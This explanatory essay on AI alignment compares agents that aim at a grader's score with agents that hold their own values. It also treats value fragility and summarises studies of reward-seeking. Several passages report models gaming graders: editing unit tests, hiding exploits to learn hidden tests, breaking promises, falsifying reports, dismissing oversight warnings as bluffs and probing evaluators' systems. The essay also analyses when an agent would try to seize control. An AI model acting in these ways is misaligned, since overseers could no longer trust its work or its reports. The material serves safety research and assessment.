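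The comparison favours the value route only if the wrong lessons have little in common. If the designers repeat the same mistake, such as rewarding every photograph, the agent can learn to take photographs. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random errors in a checker likewise did far less damage than errors the model could trigger. But those experiments measured task performance, not what the models valued, so they support the reasoning only by analogy. The comparison also leaves open how accurate the resulting values would have to be.

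Foster and Shah ended in closer agreement than they began. Foster suggested that the underlying problem is understanding why a model makes its decisions. If designers had that understanding, he would use it to shape the agent's values directly rather than monitor an agent that still wanted to fool its grader and rely on the monitoring never failing. Shah agreed that such understanding would be a leading way to evaluate plans.

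But Shah also saw an advantage in aiming at a grader, because designers often do not know what they want. If they cannot decide between diamonds and sapphires, a grader can give high scores to plans that help them decide, and its scores can change when they change their minds. An agent that already values diamonds lacks this flexibility. Shah would choose the grader-optimiser for such tasks if he had to choose. Foster still preferred to give the agent values, though he accepted that the choice was not obvious. He also accepted that some useful values, such as helping people who are hurt, already refer to what other people need.

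### Making the choice

Turner is right that a capable agent that makes long plans and can learn how its evaluator works should not have the evaluator's output as its goal. If it did, it would always have a reason to look for the evaluator's errors, and the designers would have to find them first. Turner's advice holds even if he is wrong that secure graders are impossible, because nobody has shown how to confirm that a grader is secure over so many plans.

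Designers can still use an evaluator to check plans that the agent made for other reasons. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of an interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal workings for signs of unwanted goals. A system is less likely to exploit such a tool when the system's goal has little to do with the tool's output. Training the system to pass the check would weaken this protection. So would sending rejected plans back for revision until one passed, because the check would then become part of the search.

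Aiming at an evaluator is easier to defend for an agent with few possible actions, or with steps so short that the overseer can judge each one well. Shah later co-wrote the MONA paper, whose method keeps the flexibility he valued in a grader. The overseer still has to be hard to mislead about a single action.

Turner later reread his argument and still thought well of it. He called it a medium-sized insight into how agents think, which might eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to act as agents. An assessor should look at the instructions given to those systems as well as their training. A prompt that tells an agent to get the highest possible score from a reviewer gives it the aim Turner warned against, whatever its training taught it to value. It is safer for the prompt to describe the result the reviewer is supposed to check for and leave out the score.

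## Judge how accurate an agent's own values must be

An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to fool its own evaluator, but it may still want slightly the wrong thing. Some researchers expect an agent with roughly the right values to produce roughly the right results. Others expect a powerful agent to turn a small difference in values into the loss of nearly everything people care about.

An agent's values can be wrong in at least three ways. The agent can care about the right things in the wrong proportions, fail to care about something that matters, or have a mistaken concept of something it cares about. Stronger optimisation affects these errors differently, so an assessor needs to know which errors an agent has and how large they are.

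### The case for tolerance

Turner's main example is a person who likes sweets. In his account, this liking consists of a few thousand small dispositions that experience has built up. One makes the person grab a sweet they see in front of them. Another makes them plan to get sweets when they are hungry and low on sugar. A third makes their mouth water when they are a little hungry and someone mentions sweets. The person would still like sweets if the third disappeared, or if some of the others grew stronger or weaker or came into play at a different level of hunger.

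Turner does name some properties that the dispositions must keep. If they all referred to flowers instead of sweets, the person would eat flowers when hungry. They must also be strong enough, and arise in enough situations, to affect what the person does.

He thinks that even a serious fault can be harmless if nothing sets it off. For example, a person might have an impulse that takes over completely when they see one particular QR code. Their life would probably be much the same without the impulse. But this depends on nobody looking for the trigger. Someone who wanted to control that person would only have to find the code and show it to them.

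The two diamond fanatics who prefer different colours also show how a difference in values can be tolerable. Suppose each counts a stone of the preferred colour as worth 1.1 and any other diamond as worth 1. If the one who prefers white makes only white stones, the one who prefers pink still gets 91% of the value of an all-pink world. The loss is small because the two agree about most of what makes a stone valuable. If the one who prefers pink cared only about pink stones, the all-white world would be worthless to them.

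A simple bound makes this precise. Let V(p) be the true value of a plan p, and U(p) the value the agent's own standard gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than e on any plan. If the agent picks p*, and q is the truly best plan, then

V(p*) ≥ U(p*) − e ≥ U(q) − e ≥ V(q) − 2e.

The agent therefore loses at most 2e, however hard it searches. With the fanatics, e is 0.1 per diamond, and the loss of 0.1 is within the limit of 0.2. But the error has to be small on every plan, and tests on sampled plans can't establish that.

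Shah has defended tolerating errors in a narrower case, where an agent has his present values instead of the values he would reach after ideal reflection. He thought the difference between two such agents was small enough to ignore, and said that if it were the only source of danger, he would work on something else. He reasoned that a careful and intelligent agent with his present values would try to work out what it would want on reflection, and would probably succeed.

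That argument starts with an agent that already has a particular person's values. Shah did not extend it to whatever values training produces. He agreed with Turner that deleting one disposition would not destroy a value, but he still worried that designers would reward the wrong thing.

### The claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, made the opposing case in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is steered by something that has inherited human values in detail. Cross and colleagues credit him with several examples in which slightly altered human values lead to undesirable worlds. In a typical example of this kind, designers forget to include variety among the values, and people relive a single pleasant experience forever.

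Turner objected that people often argue about whether value is fragile without specifying what they mean. Fragility is how much worse the results get when the values change by a given amount. This depends on the kind of change and on the system acting on the values. A system that searches for the highest possible score may do great harm with a flawed standard that a more limited system could use safely.

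Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubted that the standard examples apply to learned values. They mostly describe someone who writes down a list and forgets an item, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces may learn an imperfect representation of a face, but its output usually looks very much like a face. Grace expected errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

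In one of the two main replies, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said that "slightly wrong" means nothing until someone specifies how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two outcomes that are nearly the same in an AI's representation of the world may be very different to a person. The other reply concerned what happens when a search pushes a learned concept to its limit. When researchers search without restrictions for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they tend to get noise and odd repeating patterns.

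Grace's argument is therefore stronger for a system that produces typical examples of what it has learned than for one that searches for an extreme example, although the same network may do both.

### Wrong weights

The mildest kind of error is to value the right things in the wrong proportions. Suppose the true value of an outcome is 2a + b, where a and b are the nonnegative amounts of two goods that people value, but the agent values the outcome at a + 2b. How much the error matters depends on which combinations of a and b are possible.

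If a + b can be at most 1, people would choose a = 1 and b = 0, which is worth 2. The agent chooses a = 0 and b = 1, which is worth 1 to people, half the best possible value.

If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1 instead, the more there is of one good, the more of the other people must give up to increase it further. People would choose a = 0.89 and b = 0.45, which is worth 2.24 to them. The agent swaps the two amounts, and its choice is worth 1.79 to people, or 80% of the maximum.

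If a and b can each reach 1 independently, both sides choose a = b = 1 and no value is lost. The table shows the share of the best possible value that agents with different values achieve.

| What the agent values | Each good up to 1 | a² + b² ≤ 1 | a + b ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1a + b | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| a + 1.1b | 100% | 93% | 50% |
| a + 2b | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| a + 10b | 100% | 53% | 50% |
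| b only | 33% to 100% | 45% | 50% |

With the curved limit, the loss grows smoothly with the error, and very small errors have almost no effect. The share of value achieved is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so an error of 6 degrees loses about 0.5%. With the straight limit, an error has no effect until it reverses which good the agent prefers, and then half the value is lost at once. Wentworth suggested a similar test for the general case. Near the best outcome, an error matters most if it moves the world in a direction that the constraints allow and in which value falls steeply.

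The strength of the search matters because goods compete only when no slack is left. Suppose people value 2a + b, the limit is a + b ≤ 1, and the world starts at a = b = 0.2, which is worth 0.6 to people. An agent that values a + 2b might first remove waste and reach a = b = 0.5, which is worth 1.5. It would then trade a for b until it reached a = 0 and b = 1, which is worth 1. True value rises and then falls, as in overoptimisation, but it ends above where it started. If people had already reached a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which is worth 1.9, the same agent would reduce true value from the start, until it fell to 1.

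#### The trade-off theorem

Cross and colleagues proved a general result about agents of this kind. They treat human value as a function that increases with each of several attributes. The agent's values also increase with each attribute but may weigh them differently. The set of possible attribute levels is bounded. Its efficient frontier consists of the outcomes in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

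By the theorem, a strong enough search by some such agent will bring true value down to η or below if and only if the frontier contains an outcome worth η or less. Caring about every attribute therefore guarantees only that the agent will end up somewhere on the frontier, possibly at its worst point. One way to make an agent end up at or very near a chosen point is to have it care almost entirely about whichever attribute is furthest below its level at that point.

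In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Its budget is fixed, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. For some weightings of the two goals, the agent's best option is to serve as many meals as possible and give up customer satisfaction entirely.

The worst point on the frontier is usually better than the worst possible outcome. With a + b ≤ 1, the agent's choice of a = 0 and b = 1 is still better than having nothing. But if a + b had to equal exactly 1, every possible outcome would be on the frontier, and the agent's choice would be the worst of all. Cross and colleagues prove that a complete catastrophe is possible only if there is some outcome for which no other outcome is at least as good in every respect or at least as bad in every respect. They consider such cases possible but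 not very natural, and they say the same of cases where no error in the weights can do harm, such as the case where each good can reach 1 independently.

The theorem does not give the probability of a bad result. With the curved limit, even an agent that gives b ten times the weight of a achieves 53% of the best value, compared with 45% at the worst point on the frontier. An agent that adds up weighted goods reaches that worst point only if it ignores a completely. Wrong weights are most dangerous when goods are easy to exchange for one another, because a small error can then lead the agent to put everything into the wrong good.

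### Missing attributes

An agent may also not care about something at all. Cross and colleagues report that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models human value as a list of attributes and identifies conditions under which leaving out any one of them always leads to catastrophe. Two calculations show what such conditions must cover.

The first is how far the agent can use up the missing attribute. Suppose people value a and b equally, but the agent cares only about b. It can give up x units of a to produce √x units of b, which changes the true value by √x − x.

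| Units of a given up | Gain in b | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 100 | 10 | −90 |

The agent does some good at first, so it would look safe in an early trial. Later gains in b are smaller and use up more of a, but the agent has no reason to stop. The harm is limited only by how much of a there is to lose. If producing b did not use up any a, leaving a out would not cause this harm.

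The second calculation concerns whether other goods can make up for the missing one. Suppose ten goods share a fixed budget, and total value is the sum of the square roots of their shares. An agent that forgets one good and divides the budget equally among the other nine still gets 95% of the best value. If value is instead the product of the ten amounts, forgetting one reduces it to zero. Yudkowsky's examples are of this second type, since having more of everything else wouldn't much improve a world without consciousness.

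Giving a good the wrong weight can do much less harm than leaving it out, when the value of each good depends on how much there is of the others. If true value is a × b and a + b = 1, the best outcome is an equal split. An agent that maximises a × b² gives a third to a and two thirds to b, and still achieves 89% of the best value. An agent that maximises only b gives nothing to a, so the true value is zero.

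Neth reviewed the 2020 result in 2026 and found it insightful but limited in the kinds of error it considered. Neth thought it was just as worthwhile to study agents whose values respond to every attribute but are still simpler than human values. Cross and colleagues took up that suggestion in their work on trade-offs. The suggestion fits Grace's point that a system trained on a lot of human material is more likely to represent something badly than to leave it out.

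If an agent's values leave out something people care about, the agent has no internal reason to correct the omission, even if it knows that people care. People have to correct it before the agent uses up too much of what was left out.

### Wrong concepts

A wrong concept is harder to detect than a wrong weight because it may match the right one in every case anyone has tried. For example, an agent that counts clear quartz as diamond behaves correctly in a world without quartz. The error does no harm until the agent can get quartz and rates that option above getting real diamonds.

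New abilities tend to create such options. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses an argument of this kind from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them desires that only tended to lead to reproduction. The difference became far more visible once people invented condoms. Similarly, it would have been hard to predict ice cream from the tastes that helped earlier humans survive.

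Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have drives quite unlike human ones, but thinks they may still be safe enough in the situations that matter. He compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. He expects recognition to tolerate a larger error in the concept of a cat, because it involves no search for the image that best fits the concept. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but people still use them successfully on pictures unlike those in the training data.

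The evidence on the second task depends on the method of search. When Carlsmith asked image generators for the most cat-like image possible, they produced reasonable pictures. He leans towards a stricter test, searching directly for the input that a network rates most confidently as a cat. This search can exploit any fault in the network's concept of a cat, whereas image generators draw on what they have learned about normal pictures.

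Designers can remove some wrong concepts during training. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner proposes to swap other objects for the diamond and penalise the agent for approaching when no diamond is present. An agent that had learned to go to gems, shiny things or objects in general would lose reward. He would do this early, before the agent can link its thinking across several steps or knows that it is in training, because at that stage it can't hide a preference for shiny objects to keep it from being trained away.

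This method separates diamonds only from the substitutes that the designers think of and can recognise. Examples of rubies and glass would rule out the concept of a shiny object, but not the concept of something that looks exactly like a diamond to the designers' instruments. A later agent with better instruments, or the ability to make convincing imitations, could reveal an error that training had missed.

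### When a small difference costs nearly everything

In notes on value fragility from 2024, Carlsmith asked when an agent with slightly different values would create a world that people considered nearly worthless. He named several conditions that make this more likely:

- The agent optimises extremely hard. Values as different as human welfare and paperclips lead to different worlds even under mild optimisation, but similar values may lead to similar choices until the search reaches extreme options.
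- The agent always wants more resources. One that gets 99% of what it wants from a small amount has much less reason to take the rest.
- It cares about the whole future, with no limit in time.
- It judges actions only by their consequences.
- It gives no weight to what other people or agents value.

The last condition can fail without making much difference. Suppose an agent gives 90% of the weight to its own goal and 10% to human values, and has to divide a fixed stock of resources between them. If every extra unit counts as much as the one before, the agent gives everything to its own goal. If value grows with the logarithm of resources for both, it gives people 10% of the stock. A little concern for people can therefore protect them if the first resources they get count for much more than later ones.

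Carlsmith also considered a world with many powerful agents, none of which shares a given person's exact values. He found no convincing argument that having many agents would help that person. If each agent optimised its own share of the world for its own goal, the result could be a mixture of things the person does not value.

#### Whether the agent tries to take control

These conditions describe what happens if the agent gets to decide the future. Carlsmith distinguishes four influences on whether it tries to do so: how satisfied the agent is with the best option people allow it, how much it wants power, how strongly it objects to the means of getting power, and how much it fears failure.

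For example, suppose taking control would be worth 100 to an agent, a failed attempt would be worth 0, and the agent has no objection to the means. If the best permitted option is worth 90, the agent gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 90%. If that option is worth 10, a chance above 10% is enough. Value fragility can make the best permitted option worth little to the agent, because it may find a world run by people almost as worthless as they would find a world run by the agent.

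More accurate values raise the value of the permitted option, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Carlsmith points out that an agent with exactly the right long-term goals might still take control if it could easily do so, because that would let it achieve those goals more reliably. He therefore distinguishes between making an agent's values good enough to run the world and making the agent refuse to take it over.

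### Rules about actions

Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably lead to a nearly worthless world. He concludes that designers should avoid building agents with long-term goals of their own, and should instead build agents that follow instructions and refuse to take harmful actions. Such an agent might pursue a long-term result because someone told it to, but it would not want that result for its own sake.

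An agent that wants as few lies as possible might lie today to prevent five tomorrow. An agent that follows a rule against lying checks whether the action it is considering is a lie and, if so, doesn't do it. It uses the concept of a lie as a test and does not search for the most honest action possible.

Carlsmith argues that a rule of this kind can still work despite an error in its concept. He imagines one agent that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second agent is harder to predict in a new situation, but it may well be honest there too. Two honest people also disagree about some unusual cases, and that alone is no reason to expect either to lie when it matters.

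The agent therefore doesn't need to be right in every imaginable case. In the dangerous situations it actually meets, it must either follow its instructions or fail in a way that is not catastrophic, such as becoming confused and stopping work instead of seizing power.

#### When the rule comes under pressure

The argument is weaker when the agent also has a strong goal that the rule prevents it from reaching. If a rule forbids one harmful route, a determined agent may look for a similar route that the rule doesn't cover, which Carlsmith discusses under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor". For example, an agent forbidden to lie could mislead people with true statements.

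In that case the rule works like a pass-or-fail evaluator, and the agent picks whichever permitted plan best serves its goal. If harmful plans serve that goal better, then whenever the agent finds a harmful plan that the rule wrongly permits, it will choose that plan. A rule that wrongly permits one in 1,000 harmful plans is reliable if the agent considers only one harmful plan. If the agent considers 1,000 and the rule's mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that the rule permits at least one.

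The rule also needs the right weight. If the weight is too low, the agent will break the rule for a large enough gain, but if the rule is absolute, the agent may become obsessed with any small chance of breaking it and stop being useful. Carlsmith favours a strong but finite weight, combined with limits on the agent's harmful options. Limiting those options reduces the number of plans on which the rule could fail.

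Carlsmith notes that people have argued that long-term goals are fragile, but have not made a comparable case about an agent's willingness to accept correction (corrigibility). Such a case would have to show that a slight change in the agent's rules would probably lead it to seek power, even though it behaved identically in training. The lack of that argument isn't evidence of safety, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are more intelligent than people and whose drives nobody understands.

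### Checking an agent for each error

An agent with a value target can tolerate all three errors under weak optimisation, but different circumstances make each of them dangerous.

| Error | Usually tolerable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | There is slack, or exchanging one good for another gets steadily more costly | Goods are easy to exchange and the search reaches the frontier |
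| Missing attribute | The agent's plans don't use it up, or other goods can replace it | The agent can keep using it up and nothing makes up for the loss |
| Wrong concept | Options resemble those on which people checked the concept | New options separate the two concepts and favour the wrong one |

An assessor can check for wrong weights by asking people to choose between efficient plans that differ in what they sacrifice, and comparing their choices with the agent's. A pair of plans is no use if one is better in every respect, since an agent with any positive weights will prefer it. The test should include plans near the extremes, where one good has almost disappeared.

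Omissions require a different test, because people may have forgotten the same attribute as the agent. The assessor can strengthen the search in stages and record everything that declines, including things nobody listed as a goal. Independent reviewers can then judge the whole result. A rise in the listed goods at the first stage is weak evidence that nothing was omitted, since the agent in the example above also did good before it did harm.

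To test for wrong concepts, the assessor should construct cases in which the intended concept and a likely substitute lead to different actions, and the wrong action is easier. Carlsmith suggests increasing an agent's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, then training and testing it again at the new level before giving it more important work. The assessor must repeat the tests because an agent that rejected every imitation it could find last year may now be able to make a better one.

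## Find out whether a trained agent aims at its grader

Designers who want an agent with a value target still have to train it, and most training uses a grader. Recent experiments on real models suggest that training on grades sometimes produces agents that aim for high grades, but not always. Designers may therefore be able to choose a value target, but the warning about grader-optimisers may also apply to agents that nobody told to seek a score.

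### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward when it can have either reward or the finished task, but not both. In his account, reward is only a signal that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever behaviour came before it.

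Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens habits that concern rubbish and bins, because those are what the robot is dealing with when the button is pressed. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Pressing it would also train the robot to press the button instead of tidying. A robot that wanted a tidy room would foresee this and leave the button alone.

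Turner disputes the common objection that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. He argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours seeking the goal or red objects just as much as seeking reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the highest-reward behaviour, but Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents because real agents never explore widely enough.

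Turner noted that he had not analysed language models. His argument is weaker for them because they are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about the grader early on, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

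The other feature is the breadth of their training, which Turner had mentioned as a possible exception. If a model trains equally on 1,000 kinds of task, a habit that suits one kind earns reward in one episode in 1,000, while the habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying it can earn reward in every episode.

Doing what the user asked also earns reward across all the tasks. Grade-seeking and doing what the user asked earn different rewards only when the grader is wrong. If a grader misjudges 1% of a million training episodes, a grade-seeking model can gain an advantage in at most 10,000 of them. How strongly training favours grade-seeking therefore depends on how often the grader makes errors the model can find and exploit.

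An agent with a different aim could earn the same grades. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously the possibility that a model aims to have each of its actions reinforced, or to be deployed whatever its reward.

### What would tell the motives apart

An agent can cheat its grader without aiming at the grade. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), each model writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A model gets the most reward by always writing 1, however bad its answers are, and the models did inflate their grades. But training would strengthen the habit of writing a high number even in a model with no concept of reward.

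A better test changes what the agent believes about its grading and keeps the task the same.

| What the agent comes to believe | Agent that wants the grade | Agent with a learned shortcut | Agent that wants to do what users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now penalises a familiar trick | Drops the trick | Repeats the trick | Had no use for the trick |
| The grader and the users prefer different styles | Follows the grader | Keeps its usual style | Follows the users |
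| Nobody will grade the work | Has no reason to do it well | Repeats the trick | Works as before |

The simplest way to run this test is to describe the new grading rule in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. When researchers told GPT-5.5 that its grader and its user preferred different coding styles, it treated the conflict as a test and followed the user. A model that cares about users could behave this way, but so could one that expects the test to reward caring about users.

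### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by putting the belief into the model through training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used the following method:

1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
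2. Have a language model expand this into thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, that never show how an AI model responds.
3. Train one copy of the tested model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The measure is

gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other authority prefers it).

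A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The second authority is necessary because models tend to assume that authorities agree. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU law on coding style and concluded that the leadership must support it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

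They then tested four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from a stage of capabilities training that included no safety training. The preferences were about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance among the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two.

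Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to complete its coding assignment.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
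| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, which suggests that it already acted as though the grader rewarded finishing. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

A fixed shortcut could not explain a 78-point change caused by a new belief about the grader. The result still does not meet Turner's definition. A model that broke its promise also finished the task, so the test never made it choose between the task and the reward. The result shows that the grader's preferences strongly influenced the model, but not that a high grade was its main goal.

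The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model does not seek the grade or that the documents did not work.

#### The same cheat in two models

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

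The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model had learned something broader than that. The second model had also learned to edit tests, but was much less influenced by the grader's preferences about code. Part of the difference may be because the documents described OpenAI's grader, while Kimi is another company's model. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster and did it more openly.

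### What models write about their scores

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of them reason about how they will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), use "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario the model is in. Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. In one test it grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain that rise.

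The model's reasoning about being evaluated depended on its incentives. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and this reasoning increased during training. It did not increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores blocked deployment.

More reasoning about reward did not always lead to worse behaviour. In one test, the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. It considered more and more ideas about what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

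Safety training had mixed effects. In a test with falsified logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the basic version of the test in which high scores blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the large fall in the first test meant that the model's motives had improved or that it had stopped writing them down.

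#### Following a hint against an instruction

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test on the same o3 checkpoints. The model is told to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint indicates that the grader rewards the other kind. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be hard to read, and it decoded the hint by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint after a warning that people would review its reasoning whenever it did, and in some of these cases it decided the warning was a bluff.

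One commenter thought that such open cheating suggested the model simply wanted reward on the current task, since a model protecting a hidden goal would not expose itself for so little gain. The researcher who ran the test replied that the two motives could not yet be distinguished, because the late checkpoint had received no safety training and so had little reason to avoid looking misaligned. The researcher still doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal.

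The dispute matters less for judging an evaluator than it first appears, because both kinds of model have an incentive to exploit the grader's errors as long as the grade counts. They may behave very differently when it no longer counts.

#### How far to trust the reasoning

The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions the transcripts that OpenAI published as examples of metagaming. OpenAI concedes that the transcripts do not directly show why the model took misaligned actions. A word such as "grader" in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of its motive, because the model may mention the grader and then ignore it.

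*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a more careful classification. Each request opens with the user claiming to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, treats the grader as a reason to comply, and expresses suspicion of a test. Only treating the grader as a reason to comply is direct evidence of grade-seeking.

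Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

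### How often current agents cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, analyses tests in which models hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string. Cheating meant going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. All five models tested tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor may have missed cases.

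The models' attempts to cheat included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. When AISI asked the models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

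Some of these actions clearly target the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. But an agent that aims only to find the string, regardless of its grade, might also search for it online.

#### Cheating that spreads between agents

How often an agent cheats also depends heavily on what it has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents; the main model was GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test and required the agent to stop and report the problem if it could not finish.

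| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so training cannot explain the differences. Part of the pattern fits an agent that aims for acceptance. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read how acceptance worked, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such statement. Copying of the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

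Other results do not fit an agent that aims only at acceptance. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, cheating by GPT-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%. When an honest teammate posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Neither message changed which code would pass, so such an agent should have ignored both.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or may copy it because it gives them a working method for a problem that has no honest solution. The second explanation would explain why most agents also copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected. Both explanations could apply to an agent that never wanted a grade for its own sake.

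Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a ranking of models from one setting may not hold in another.

### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which learns several shortcuts may also learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. If so, a harmless trick in training could lead to deception elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a study of reward hacking in production training at Anthropic (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which showed that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misaligned on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy that words the training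 prompts so that the rewarded behaviour is closer to following instructions.

OpenAI ran some of the tests from that study on o3 during its capabilities training and found no misaligned behaviour. The model reasoned a great deal about its graders but showed no sign of adopting a villainous character. It had also seldom succeeded in hacking its training tasks. The two results are compatible if the wider misalignment comes from rewarding successful hacks rather than from reasoning about graders. But they come from different models, so they do not settle the cause.

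Cheating can also carry over without any training. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

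### What to infer about a given model

An assessor can use an agent's training history to make a starting estimate of how likely it is to seek grades. Grade-seeking is more likely after long reinforcement learning on many kinds of graded task, especially if the agent could exploit the graders and often did. Later safety training lowers the estimate, but not to zero.

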